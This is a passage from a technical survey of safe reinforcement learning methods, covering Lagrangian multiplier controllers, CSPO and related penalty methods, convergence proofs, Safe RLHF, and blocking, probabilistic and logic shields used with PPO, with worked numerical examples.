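The derivative term can act before a violation. Suppose the junction policy's cost rises from 1 to 4 in one update while I is zero. The integral controller leaves λ at zero because the cost is still below the limit of 5. If K_D is also 1.25, the derivative term adds 3.75 and the proportional term subtracts 1.25, so λ rises to 2.5. The derivative term ignores falling costs, so it does not slow a recovery. Noise in the cost estimates can also trigger it, so Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional and derivative terms.

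The controllers were tested with PPO on robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged machine with twelve joints. In most Safety Gym environments, the ordinary multiplier caused oscillation or an overshoot that settled slowly. In all four environments examined closely, proportional control reduced the total constraint violation during training over a wide range of integral gains. On a hard button-pressing task, adding derivative control removed the remaining overshoot.

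The right controller gains still depend on the units of reward. If every reward is ten times larger, the multiplier that balances reward against cost is also ten times larger, and the same controller takes longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. With this correction, multiplying or dividing all rewards by ten hardly changed the learning curves.

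### Estimating the disturbance

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts λ using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from industrial engineering. ADRC treats every influence on the cost other than λ, such as reward maximisation and noise in the estimates, as one unknown disturbance. A small auxiliary equation, called the observer, estimates this disturbance from recent costs so that λ can offset it.

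ADRC also replaces the fixed limit with a target r that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to d. The resulting rule for λ has proportional, integral and derivative terms in the difference between cost and target, plus a correction for the target's acceleration. Ordinary PID control is a special case of this rule. If the junction policy starts at a steady cost of 9 and the target's speed setting is 0.1, the target is still 7.9 after ten updates and 5.2 after fifty. The controller therefore allows violations early in training to avoid overcorrecting.

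Zhang and colleagues compared the controllers on tasks including one where a simulated racing car must reach goals. With PPO, the cost on that task exceeded the limit during 81 per cent of training under the ordinary multiplier, 72 per cent under PID and 47 per cent under ADRC. The standard deviations across five runs were around 20 percentage points. On a task where a car pushes an object, the figures were 68, 62 and 42 per cent. ADRC was clearly better than the other two, but the cost still exceeded the limit for more than two fifths of training on both tasks.

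The gradual target seems to account for much of the gain. In a separate test on the racing task, the full method exceeded the limit 33 per cent of the time, and removing the target raised this to 65 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say their method removes the need to tune the observer by trial and error, but their results still depend heavily on the other settings. The violation rate ranged from 20 to 70 per cent as one gain went from 0.01 to 1, although every setting did better than PID's 79 per cent.

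These controllers all apply the same multiplier to every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. The network can wrongly raise the multiplier in safe states near a hazard, and it worsens the oscillations, so the method stabilises it with a quadratic penalty on violations.

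### CSPO and the slope of the constraint

A change in λ affects the cost more when the cost is sensitive to the policy's parameters. CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, measures this sensitivity and adjusts the correction to it. It starts from the smallest change in parameters that would bring the predicted cost back to the limit:

Δθ = −( g / ‖∇g‖² ) · ∇g

Where the cost gradient is steep, a short step is enough, and a long one would overshoot. CSPO asks for only a fraction α of this correction, because the gradient comes from noisy samples. It builds the correction into the loss that the policy minimises:

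loss = −(clipped reward surrogate) + λg + (α/2) · w · max(0, g)², where w = 1/‖∇g‖²

In the gradient of the loss, the weight on the cost gradient is λ + αw·max(0, g). CSPO thus adds to λ a term proportional to the violation, with a gain set by the measured gradient. In the junction model, ‖∇g‖² corresponds to 0.8, so w is 1.25. With α = 0.3 and an excess of 4, the weight rises by 1.5, which lowers the cost by an extra 1.2, or 30 per cent of the excess. The added term is zero at feasible policies, so it does not change the solutions of the original problem.

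C-TRPO was one of eleven methods that Belouadah and colleagues compared with CSPO on the nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, where the cost limit was 25. Each run lasted 10 million steps. These are the final results for the three closest relatives:

| Task | Return: PPO-Lagrangian | Return: PID | Return: CSPO | Final cost: PPO-Lagrangian | Final cost: PID | Final cost: CSPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
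| Ant velocity | 3,134 | 3,190 | 3,232 | 24.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Half-cheetah velocity | 1,841 | 2,798 | 2,008 | 24.6 | 24.2 | 15.5 |
| Hopper velocity | 607 | 1,579 | 1,692 | 22.6 | 21.4 | 7.1 |
| Humanoid velocity | 6,415 | 6,417 | 6,497 | 25.5 | 26.4 | 18.0 |
| Swimmer velocity | 64 | 67 | 91 | 30.5 | 24.7 | 4.8 |
| Car button | 0.5 | −1.4 | 0.7 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 23.4 |
| Car goal | 27.7 | 6.2 | 27.1 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 24.0 |
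| Point button | 9.1 | 1.4 | 10.2 | 24.1 | 24.0 | 24.4 |
| Point goal | 21.8 | 6.4 | 23.8 | 22.0 | 25.1 | 23.7 |

CSPO ended below the limit on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian and PID each ended above it on four. CSPO earned a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian on eight tasks, though several of the differences were within the margin of error. PID earned a much higher return on half-cheetah but did badly on all four navigation tasks. Poorly suited gains may explain the navigation results, since Zhang and colleagues describe PID as highly sensitive to its gains.

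CSPO also recovered from violations faster than PPO-Lagrangian and PID on every task. On the point goal task, it took an average of 3.1 epochs (batches of 20,000 steps) to get back below the limit, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 6.5 for PID. But faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations. On the ant task, Belouadah and colleagues counted about 123 violations for CSPO and 122 for PPO-Lagrangian.

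The comparison somewhat favours CSPO because Belouadah and colleagues set α separately for each type of task, using 0.85 for velocity and 0.3 for navigation. They also tried a rule that adjusts α to the size of the violation, which controlled cost about as well but did not consistently improve reward. They acknowledge that CSPO depends on accurate cost gradients, which are hard to estimate when costs are rare. This is common in safety problems, where a collision may occur only once in thousands of steps.

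PPO-Lagrangian compares well with CPO, although it lacks CPO's bound. In the same experiments, PPO-Lagrangian's final cost was lower than CPO's on all four navigation tasks, by between 0.6 and 7.5, but higher on the ant and humanoid tasks.

### Fixed penalties and barriers

A learned multiplier always lags somewhat behind changes in cost, so some methods compute the weight on cost directly from the current cost. Belouadah and colleagues describe several that work with PPO.

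Penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O) multiplies any predicted violation of the cost limit by a fixed penalty factor κ. Below the limit, the policy follows only the reward gradient. Above it, the update also includes the cost gradient, weighted by κ. If κ is at least as large as the best multiplier for the constrained problem, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions. In the junction example, this requires κ ≥ 5. With κ = 3, reward outweighs the penalty and the cost keeps rising past the limit. With κ = 20, the value in Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, the weight on the cost gradient jumps from zero to four times the minimum needed when the policy crosses the limit. This high weight also magnifies any error in the cost gradient.

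Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) adds a logarithmic barrier, (1/t)·log(d − Jc), to PPO's objective, where t sets how sharp the barrier is. The barrier's gradient penalises cost with weight 1/(t·(d − Jc)), which grows without bound as the expected cost Jc approaches the limit d. The junction policy settles where this weight equals 5. With t = 20 and a limit of 0.05 per approach, that is an expected cost of 0.04, so the policy earns less reward than the limit allows. Raising t to 100 raises that cost to 0.048 but makes the gradient change more abruptly near the limit.

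The logarithm is undefined once the cost reaches d, so IPO must start from a feasible policy and stay feasible. Stooke and colleagues point out that random starting policies and noisy cost estimates make this difficult. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests, IPO ended above the limit on eight of the nine tasks, with costs of up to 34.7.

Augmented proximal policy optimisation (APPO) keeps a learned multiplier λ and adds a quadratic penalty of strength σ. The weight on the cost gradient becomes max(0, λ + σg), so the penalty takes effect slightly before the policy reaches the limit. APPO recovered from violations faster than CSPO on the ant, humanoid and half-cheetah tasks. However, σ also sets the step size for updating λ, and Belouadah and colleagues warn that this can make λ grow too quickly.

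| Method | Weight on the cost gradient below the limit | Weight above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | λ | λ |
| CSPO | λ | λ + αwg |
| P3O | 0 | κ |
| IPO | 1/(t·(d − Jc)) | undefined |
| APPO | max(0, λ + σg) | λ + σg |

First-order constrained optimisation in policy space (FOCOPS) changes the target of the update. It first works out the best new action probabilities in each state, ignoring the limits of the neural network:

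π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( (A_r − λA_c)/τ )

The temperature τ controls how far the target moves from the old policy. At the junction, with λ = 7 and τ = 2, the probability of pulling out falls from 0.40 to 0.20. FOCOPS then trains the network to match the target probabilities by reducing the KL divergence between the network's policy and the target. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests, FOCOPS earned the highest return on half-cheetah of the methods that stayed within the cost limit, 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, but its final cost on point goal was 30.8.

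### What the convergence proofs cover

Proofs for methods with a learned multiplier rely on strong duality. This means that if L is maximised over policies for each value of the multiplier, the smallest of those maxima equals the best return of any feasible policy. Kushwaha and colleagues explain why this holds when states and actions are finite. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, so the problem is a linear program. The result requires that the policy can choose any action probabilities in any state and that a feasible policy exists. For CSPO, Belouadah and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit.

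Even with strong duality, finding the optimal multiplier may not be enough to find the optimal policy. When the multiplier is 5, pulling out and waiting are equally good, so it does not determine how often the vehicle should do each. If it is slightly lower, the best response is always to pull out, and if it is slightly higher, always to wait. But the best feasible policy pulls out on 10 per cent of the risky approaches. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the solution may have to be a mixture of several policies.

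The average over training is easier to control. The multiplier rises by at least η(Jc − d) at each update, so adding up T updates gives

average excess ≤ (final λ − initial λ) / (ηT)

If λ stays bounded, the average cost therefore approaches the limit or falls below it. In the junction model λ never exceeds 10, so the average excess is at most 0.08 after a hundred updates. Over one cycle the costs are 9, 9, 5, 1, 1 and 5, which average 5, although two of the six policies have nearly twice the permitted cost. An engineer could use this result by saving every policy and choosing one at random for each run. Engineers normally deploy the final policy instead, and the average does not limit its cost.

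The inequality holds for neural networks too, but nothing ensures that λ stays bounded. A network may get stuck at a policy whose cost is above the limit and whose gradient gives no direction that reduces it. λ then rises indefinitely without effect. Capping λ does not help, because at the cap it stops increasing with further violations and the inequality no longer applies.

Stronger results, which show that the policy itself converges, require the policy and the multiplier to learn at very different speeds. Stooke and colleagues cite proofs by Tessler and colleagues and by Paternain and colleagues in which the multiplier changes more slowly, giving the policy time to adapt to each value of the multiplier. They observe that training may then pass through many infeasible policies before the penalty takes full effect. The CSPO proof reverses the speeds, with very small policy steps and a comparatively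 fast multiplier. It shows convergence to an approximate solution of the surrogate problem, where the violation is at most ε and small changes bring almost no further improvement. Halving ε multiplies the bound on the number of updates by 64.

In practice, PPO-Lagrangian does not meet these conditions. The policy takes many clipped steps on each batch and the multiplier changes after every batch, so neither is reliably slow relative to the other. Belouadah and colleagues prove convergence for idealised single steps with smooth, bounded functions, but the version of CSPO they tested makes several passes over each batch and uses learned critics. Zhang and colleagues' stability analysis applies to a simplified model in which λ acts on the cost like a force on a moving object.

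### A cost model for language

Safe RLHF (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applies a learned multiplier to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one reward model on people's preferences between responses. Dai and colleagues instead had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. PPO-Lagrangian maximised the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, so the designers did not have to set the relative weight of helpfulness and harm in advance.

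The cost model gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones in the average. If nine responses in ten score −1 and the tenth scores +5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one response in ten is harmful.

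## Shields that block actions, and the gradient error they cause

A learned penalty makes unsafe actions rarer over many updates, whereas a shield can rule them out from the first step of training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted shields from earlier work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. They compute the shield before training, from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment.

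### From a specification to permitted actions

Alshiekh and colleagues write the specification in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second the agent sets the inflow valve to open or closed, and it has to learn which water levels save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Part of the specification reads:

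G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

Under the last clause, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

The first stage turns this formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. The automaton tracks what the formula depends on (here, the time since the last switch) and enters an error state after a violation. A second automaton, the abstraction, describes which water levels can follow from each valve setting. It contains no probabilities and nothing about energy. Combining the two gives a game with 602 states. In each round the environment picks any change in the level that the abstraction allows, and the agent picks a valve setting. The agent loses if the game reaches the error state.

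The winning region W is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing for ever, whatever the environment does. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to find it by working backwards. The algorithm starts with the unsafe states and adds every state in which, for each action the agent could take, the environment has a reply that leads into the set. It repeats this until the set stops growing. The states left over form W, and the shield permits these actions:

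permitted(s) = { a : every possible next state is in W }

For the tank, this means that the agent may not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of the fastest inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. The agent also may not close the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away before it may open the valve again. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then make a violation unavoidable.

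### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. Post-posed shields are easier to add to existing code and work even with a policy that has finished training.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested both kinds of shield with Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, and with related algorithms. In one test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, whereas the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Koenighofer and colleagues later used preemptive shields with PPO in a grid world where a delivery drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone. They assumed in their model that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. Over five runs, the shielded agent had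 no collisions and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed to reach a similar reward.

### Data from one policy, gradient from another

Shielding PPO takes more care than shielding Q-learning because PPO's gradient requires data from the current policy, and a shield changes which policy gathers the data. In the earlier example, the vehicle waits with probability 0.5, creeps forward with 0.25 and pulls out with 0.25. A car is close, so a preemptive shield blocks pulling out. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z = 0.75, gives the shielded policy π+, which waits with probability 0.67 and creeps forward with 0.33.

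The network outputs a score for each action, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to give probabilities. For a softmax policy, the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the logits is 1 − π(a|s) for the chosen action and minus the action's own probability for each of the others. If the vehicle waits, this gives, in the order wait, creep, pull out:

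∇log π = (0.50, −0.25, −0.25)
∇log π+ = (0.33, −0.33, 0)

The first line is wrong for this data because it lowers the logit of pulling out as if the vehicle had chosen to wait, when the shield allowed only waiting.

Since π+(a|s) = π(a|s)/Z for every permitted action, the two gradients always differ by the same vector, ∇log Z. Multiplying by the estimated advantages and averaging over the actions of π+ gives

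update using π = update using π+ + Ā · ∇log Z

where Ā is the mean estimated advantage in that state. If the critic has learned the shielded policy's expected return exactly, Ā is zero and the error averages out, leaving only extra noise. If the critic is wrong, the error remains. Let the expected returns be 8 for waiting and 11 for creeping, so that the true average under π+ is 9:

| Critic's estimate for the state | Average gradient using π (wait, creep, pull out) | Average gradient using π+ |
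|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | −0.50, +0.75, −0.25 | −0.67, +0.67, 0 |
| 9 | −0.67, +0.67, 0 | −0.67, +0.67, 0 |
| 10 | −0.83, +0.58, +0.25 | −0.67, +0.67, 0 |

In the last row, the critic's value estimate is too high, and the update makes pulling out more likely even though the vehicle never tried it. Many PPO implementations also shift the advantages to average zero over the whole batch, which leaves a nonzero average in most individual states.

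*Gym-μRTS* (2021), a study of agents for a real-time strategy game, uses the term naive action masking for this mistake of sampling with the mask but updating without it. Naive masking can match the correct version on simple tasks but did clearly worse in the full game, possibly because critics are more accurate in the simple tasks.

Replacing actions causes a different error, which remains even with a perfect critic. Suppose a post-posed shield replaces every attempt to pull out with waiting. The vehicle then waits with probability 0.75 and creeps with probability 0.25, for an average return of 8.75. If the batch records the executed action, the average gradient using π is (−0.56, +0.56, 0). The true gradient of the shielded return is (−0.38, +0.56, −0.19). The two differ because a quarter of the time the policy chooses to pull out, but the batch records the action as waiting.

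The fix is to record the action the policy proposed, with its probability under π, and to treat the shield as part of the environment. A blocked "pull out" then has the same effect as "wait", and PPO's formula is correct again. Koenighofer and colleagues advise tying the reward to the action the shield chose. This suits Q-learning, which can learn from actions its own policy did not select, but in PPO it causes the error above unless the implementation also corrects the probabilities.

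### Masking inside the network

A preemptive shield can be built into the policy. Before the softmax, the network adds a very large negative number to the logit of each blocked action. The softmax gives those actions a probability of practically zero and renormalises the rest. The network's output is therefore π+, and differentiating its log gives ∇log π+. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) proves that this yields a valid policy gradient, and that the gradient for a blocked action's logit is zero. The proof needs the mask to be independent of the network's parameters, which holds for a shield computed in advance.

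PPO evaluates each recorded action again at every pass over the batch, so it has to store the mask along with the state. The ratio must then use masked probabilities both above and below the line:

ρ+ = π′+(a|s) / π+(a|s) = ρ · Z/Z′

Z′ is the total probability that the policy in training, π′, gives to the permitted actions. Without the mask, the clip limits changes in the base probabilities when it should limit changes in the shielded probabilities. If an update changes the base probabilities from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the unmasked ratio for both waiting and creeping is 1.2, the upper clipping limit, but the shielded vehicle behaves exactly as before. If the new probabilities are instead 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the unmasked ratio for creeping is again 1.2, but the shielded vehicle is now 29 per cent more likely to creep.

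Applying the mask to only one of the two probabilities in the ratio is worse. If the code stores the masked probability of waiting as 0.67 and then recomputes it without the mask as 0.5, the ratio is 0.75 before training has changed anything. This is below the clipping range, and waiting has a negative advantage in this example, so clipping removes its gradient from the first step. The KL check and the entropy bonus, which many implementations add to encourage exploration, should use the masked distribution for the same reason.

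The mask can also depend on history. With 50 litres in the tank, the agent may switch the valve if the last switch was five seconds ago, but not if it was one second ago. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore give the learner the shield's state as well as the environment's. With both included in the state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on such processes also converges with the shield. PPO with a neural network has no such general guarantee, but its critic still needs an input from which it can predict the return.

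### The premises of "no violation at any step"

The guarantee holds because the run starts in the winning region W, which contains no unsafe state, and never leaves it. Every state in W has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action keeps the run in W whatever the environment does. The proof does not depend on the policy, its gradient or its training, so it covers an untrained network as well as a trained one. A masking error in PPO's update can therefore ruin the reward without causing a violation, as long as the shield still checks every action the agent executes.

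The abstraction must include everything the real environment can do. If the pump can deliver 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 102. The shield gives no protection after such a surprise, because Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, so the shield then permits every action. This keeps the shield from blocking actions because of events that the abstraction rules out, but an engineer should add a separate alarm. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest a fallback such as braking or landing for a state outside the winning region.

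The shield also depends on accurate information about the current state. A shield that keeps a vehicle out of every state labelled "collision" cannot ensure that the camera detects the other car. If the measurement error has a known limit, the shield can allow for it. For example, if the tank's gauge may be wrong by up to 2 litres, the shield can block opening the valve at readings above 91 and closing it at readings below 6.

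Shielding is harder under partial observability, where the agent never sees some of the facts that matter. The shield has to keep a set of all the states that fit the observations so far, and permit an action only if it is safe for the whole set. If a parked van blocks a vehicle's view, for example, the shield has to assume that a car may be coming. Checking each possible state separately is not enough. Suppose an obstacle is hidden in fog, in either the left or the right half of the lane. Driving on is safe in each case alone, since the vehicle can swerve to the other side at the next step. But no single swerve is safe in both cases, so driving on is unsafe unless the obstacle comes into view before the vehicle has to swerve.

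The game must therefore be solved over sets of states, and 20 possible hidden states give more than a million sets. Koenighofer and colleagues note that computing policies for partially observable problems is hard or even undecidable. Practical shields permit only some of the safe actions, which preserves the guarantee but may stop the agent from doing its task. Koenighofer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Carr and colleagues in which such shields kept the agent safe on non-trivial examples and could speed up learning.

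Finally, a safe action has to exist. If the starting state is outside W, no shield can give the guarantee. This happens easily when the model treats the environment as an opponent. For example, W is empty if other drivers might ram the vehicle at any moment. The engineer then has to weaken the specification or accept some risk. When every action is blocked, the mask also fails without raising an error, because adding the same large negative number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged and the network acts as if it had no shield.

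### Shields that accept some risk

Probabilistic shields replace the opponent with known transition probabilities. For each state, the designer computes the minimal risk, which is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. Jansen and colleagues used this minimal risk in a shield published in 2020. According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), that shield blocks an action if δ times the action's minimal risk exceeds the state's minimal risk, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows only actions with at most twice the state's minimal risk. Koenighofer and colleagues describe a variant with a fixed threshold ε on the minimal risk over a set number of steps.

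Neither rule bounds the risk of a whole run, because each check calculates risk as if the agent will take the safest action at every later step. Suppose a journey has 20 junctions and ends on an icy road with an unavoidable collision risk of 2 per cent. At each junction, the vehicle can wait without risk or take a short gap with a 1 per cent risk. Taking one gap raises the minimal risk from 2 to 2.98 per cent, which both rules allow at δ = 0.5 and ε = 5 per cent. They allow the same choice at every later junction, so a vehicle can take all 20 gaps, for a total collision risk of 19.8 per cent.

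These shields can still be useful. Koenighofer and colleagues trained PPO to fly a drone between buildings, with a 5 per cent chance at each step that wind would push it off course. Lower values of the shield's threshold, ε, led to fewer violations. Agents with ε at 0.03 or 0.05 also learned faster and collected more reward than agents with no shield or with ε = 0. Setting ε to 0 forced the drone to fly all the way around a building.

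Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both make every policy meet a risk limit strictly between 0 and 1 and leave unchanged every policy that already meets it. In their counterexample, the agent moves to one of two states with equal probability, and each state has a safe action and a disastrous one. With a limit of 0.5, a policy may choose the disastrous action in one state but not in both. When the agent reaches the first state and proposes the disastrous action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second, so it must either block some acceptable policies or allow some unacceptable ones. A shield can avoid this problem only by fixing in advance where the agent may take risks.

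Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent make that decision. They add a number q to the state, the largest probability of future violation that the agent may still incur. It starts at the overall limit p. With each action, the agent also assigns a new budget q′ to each possible next state, under two conditions:

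average of q′ over the next states ≤ q, and q′ ≥ β(s′) in every next state s′

Here β(s′) is an upper bound on the minimal risk from s′, and it equals 1 in an unsafe state. Suppose p is 5 per cent in the journey above. Taking the first gap requires 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × q′ ≤ 0.05, which leaves a risk budget of 4.04 per cent. A second gap leaves 3.07 per cent and a third leaves 2.09 per cent. A fourth would leave less than the unavoidable 2 per cent risk, so the vehicle can take it only with a probability of about 9 per cent and must otherwise wait. Three gaps and the icy road give a collision risk of 4.9 per cent.

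The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The probability of a violation within zero steps from a safe state is 0, which is at most q. If the probability within n steps is at most the budget in every state, then the probability within n + 1 steps is at most the average of the next budgets, and the first condition keeps that average at or below q. The violation probability is therefore at most p for every policy that the shield allows, whether or not it has been trained. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also show that, with exact values of β, the best policy under the shield is the best of all policies within the limit. Ordinary value iteration approaches β from below and would underestimate the risk, so they use a version that gives an upper bound.

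This guarantee limits the probability of a violation in each run, so violations can still occur in training. With p = 0.01, a thousand training episodes may contain ten violations on average. The guarantee also requires the true transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran PPO inside the shield in six small environments with risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The environments included four grid worlds with bombs or lava and a Pacman game whose safety model had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training. In all four of these grid worlds, it reached the maximum reward of 1, or almost reached it. It learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO in most environments and much more slowly in the lava worlds, where the shortest path was too risky. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO learned to respect the constraint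 but did not optimise the reward in any environment.

The comparison favours the shield, because it was given the transition probabilities, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had to learn about danger by trial and error. PPO-Lagrangian also started with a multiplier of 10, in environments where the largest reward was often 1. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues relaxed the limit to 0.5 and trained for longer, CPO found the best policy in the two simplest environments, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian still failed to converge.

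Later work relaxes the need for an exact model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses shields for models with uncertain transition probabilities. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model and uses a learned critic to estimate the risk, so its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. Probabilistic logic shields lower the probability of unsafe actions instead of blocking them.

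### Removing the shield

A policy trained behind a shield is generally not safe without it. Masking gives the blocked action's logit no gradient, so training does not teach the network to avoid that action. In the three-action example, suppose training lowers the logit for waiting by 1 and raises the one for creeping by 1. The shielded vehicle then creeps with probability 0.79 and never pulls out. Without the shield, it pulls out in front of the close car with probability 0.22, compared with 0.25 before training. A post-posed shield can also make the base policy more dangerous. If waiting is the best action and the shield turns pulling out into waiting, PPO will reward both equally.

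Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say that their shield must stay active after training. They consider penalising the agent whenever it proposes an unsafe action, but point out that the final policy may still include some. Without the shield, even a rare unsafe action can take the vehicle outside the winning region, into states where it has never trained.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization*, Dey, Dasgupta and Dey try to teach the policy to avoid the actions that the shield blocks. They store these actions during PPO training and use them, with penalties, to train a second policy. The main policy then learns to imitate the second one in the states where the shield intervened. This addresses the missing gradient directly, but it does not guarantee safety. The shield is a classifier trained on the agent's failures, so the agent has to fail before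 the shield can recognise a danger. If the classifier rejects a set number of proposals in a row, the agent carries out the first one anyway.

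## Logic shields that the gradient passes through

A blocking shield must classify every action as safe or unsafe, even when its sensor readings are uncertain. If the estimated chance of an obstacle ahead is 40 per cent based on camera data, a shield with a 50 per cent cut-off treats the road as clear. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) instead reweights each action by the probability that it is safe. The shielded action probabilities are a smooth function of the policy's original ones, so PPO can differentiate through the shield.

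### From sensor readings to a shielded policy

The safety rules are written in ProbLog, a programming language in which facts and rules can have probabilities. This is a simplified version of Yang and colleagues' driving example:

```
0.3::act(brake); 0.5::act(accelerate); 0.2::act(right).
0.8::obstacle(front).
0.5::obstacle(right).
0.9::crash :- obstacle(front), act(accelerate).
crash :- obstacle(right), act(right).
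safe :- not(crash).
```

The first line gives the policy network's probabilities for the three actions, exactly one of which happens. The next two lines give sensor readings, which may come from a second network that processes camera images. The symbol ":-" means "if", so accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9.

ProbLog treats the sensor facts as independent and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which no crash happens. If the car accelerates, it avoids a crash when the road is clear (0.2) or when an obstacle is there but the crash rule does not take effect (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). The safety of accelerating, P(safe|s,a), is therefore 0.28. Steering right has a safety of 0.5 and braking has a safety of 1. Averaging over the policy gives the policy safety:

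P_π(safe|s) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.54

The shielded policy is the distribution of actions given that the outcome is safe, which follows from Bayes' rule:

π+(a|s) = P(safe|s,a) · π(a|s) / P_π(safe|s)

In the example, the probability of braking rises from 0.3 to 0.556. The probability of accelerating falls from 0.5 to 0.259, and that of steering right falls from 0.2 to 0.185. The policy safety of π+ is about 0.72. If every action had a safety of 0 or 1, the formula would give the same policy as a blocking shield with a mask. The formula is undefined when every action has a safety of 0, so an implementation still needs a fallback.

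ProbLog compiles the program once into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, and the same circuit supplies the derivatives. The program only has to describe the facts that matter for safety, whereas the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues needs the true transition probabilities for those facts. So far, ProbLog shields handle only discrete actions.

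### How much safety the shield adds

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the base policy in every state. A short calculation also gives the size of the gain. Let X be the safety of an action drawn from π, and let μ be its mean, which is P_π(safe|s). Then

P_π+(safe|s) = Σ π+(a|s) · P(safe|s,a) = E[X²]/μ = μ + Var(X)/μ

The second step substitutes the formula for π+, and the third uses E[X²] = μ² + Var(X). The gain is therefore the variance of action safety divided by its mean. In the example, the variance is 0.0976 and the mean is 0.54, so the gain is about 0.18.

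The gain is zero if all the actions the policy might take are equally unsafe. For example, if every action has a safety of 0.5, the car behaves the same with or without the shield. The gain is also small when the base policy is nearly certain of its choice. If the car accelerates with probability 0.98 and splits the rest between braking and steering right, the shield raises its policy safety only from 0.289 to 0.309, even though braking would be completely safe.

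These figures depend on the accuracy of the safety model. If q(a) is an action's true safety, the same algebra shows that the shield changes the policy's true safety by Cov(X, q)/μ, which is negative if the model tends to rate more dangerous actions as safer. Suppose the road ahead is in fact clear, and a lorry following closely reduces the true safety of braking to 0.6. The program has no rule about the lorry, so the shield still favours braking, and the policy's true safety falls from 0.78 to 0.69.

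### How training can cancel the shield

Suppose the policy is a softmax over logits z. Multiplying a probability by P(safe|s,a) and renormalising is then the same as adding a number to the logit:

π+(a|s) = softmax( z_a + log P(safe|s,a) )

For an action with a safety of 0, the added number is minus infinity, which no finite logit can offset. For accelerating, which has a safety of 0.28, it is −1.27. If accelerating earns more reward, training can raise its logit by 1.27, and the shielded car then accelerates as often as if it had no shield.

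As long as every action has some chance of being safe, a flexible enough network can therefore reach the same policies with or without the shield, so the policy with the highest return is also the same. The shield makes early exploration safer, but it does not limit how dangerous the trained policy can become. Yang and colleagues' inequality still holds because it compares the shielded policy with its own base policy, which by then is even more dangerous.

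### The two parts of the gradient

The update that Yang and colleagues call the probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG) has one part for reward and one for safety. The reward part is the ordinary policy gradient with π+ in place of π. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π+ gives

log π+(a|s) = log π(a|s) + log P(safe|s,a) − log P_π(safe|s)

The sensor networks do not change during reinforcement learning, so the middle term has no gradient with respect to θ. This leaves

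∇log π+(a|s) = ∇log π(a|s) − ∇log P_π(safe|s)

The last term corrects for the shield. Without it, the gradient has the same error as with a naive blocking shield. PPO's probability ratio must also use π+, as with a mask.

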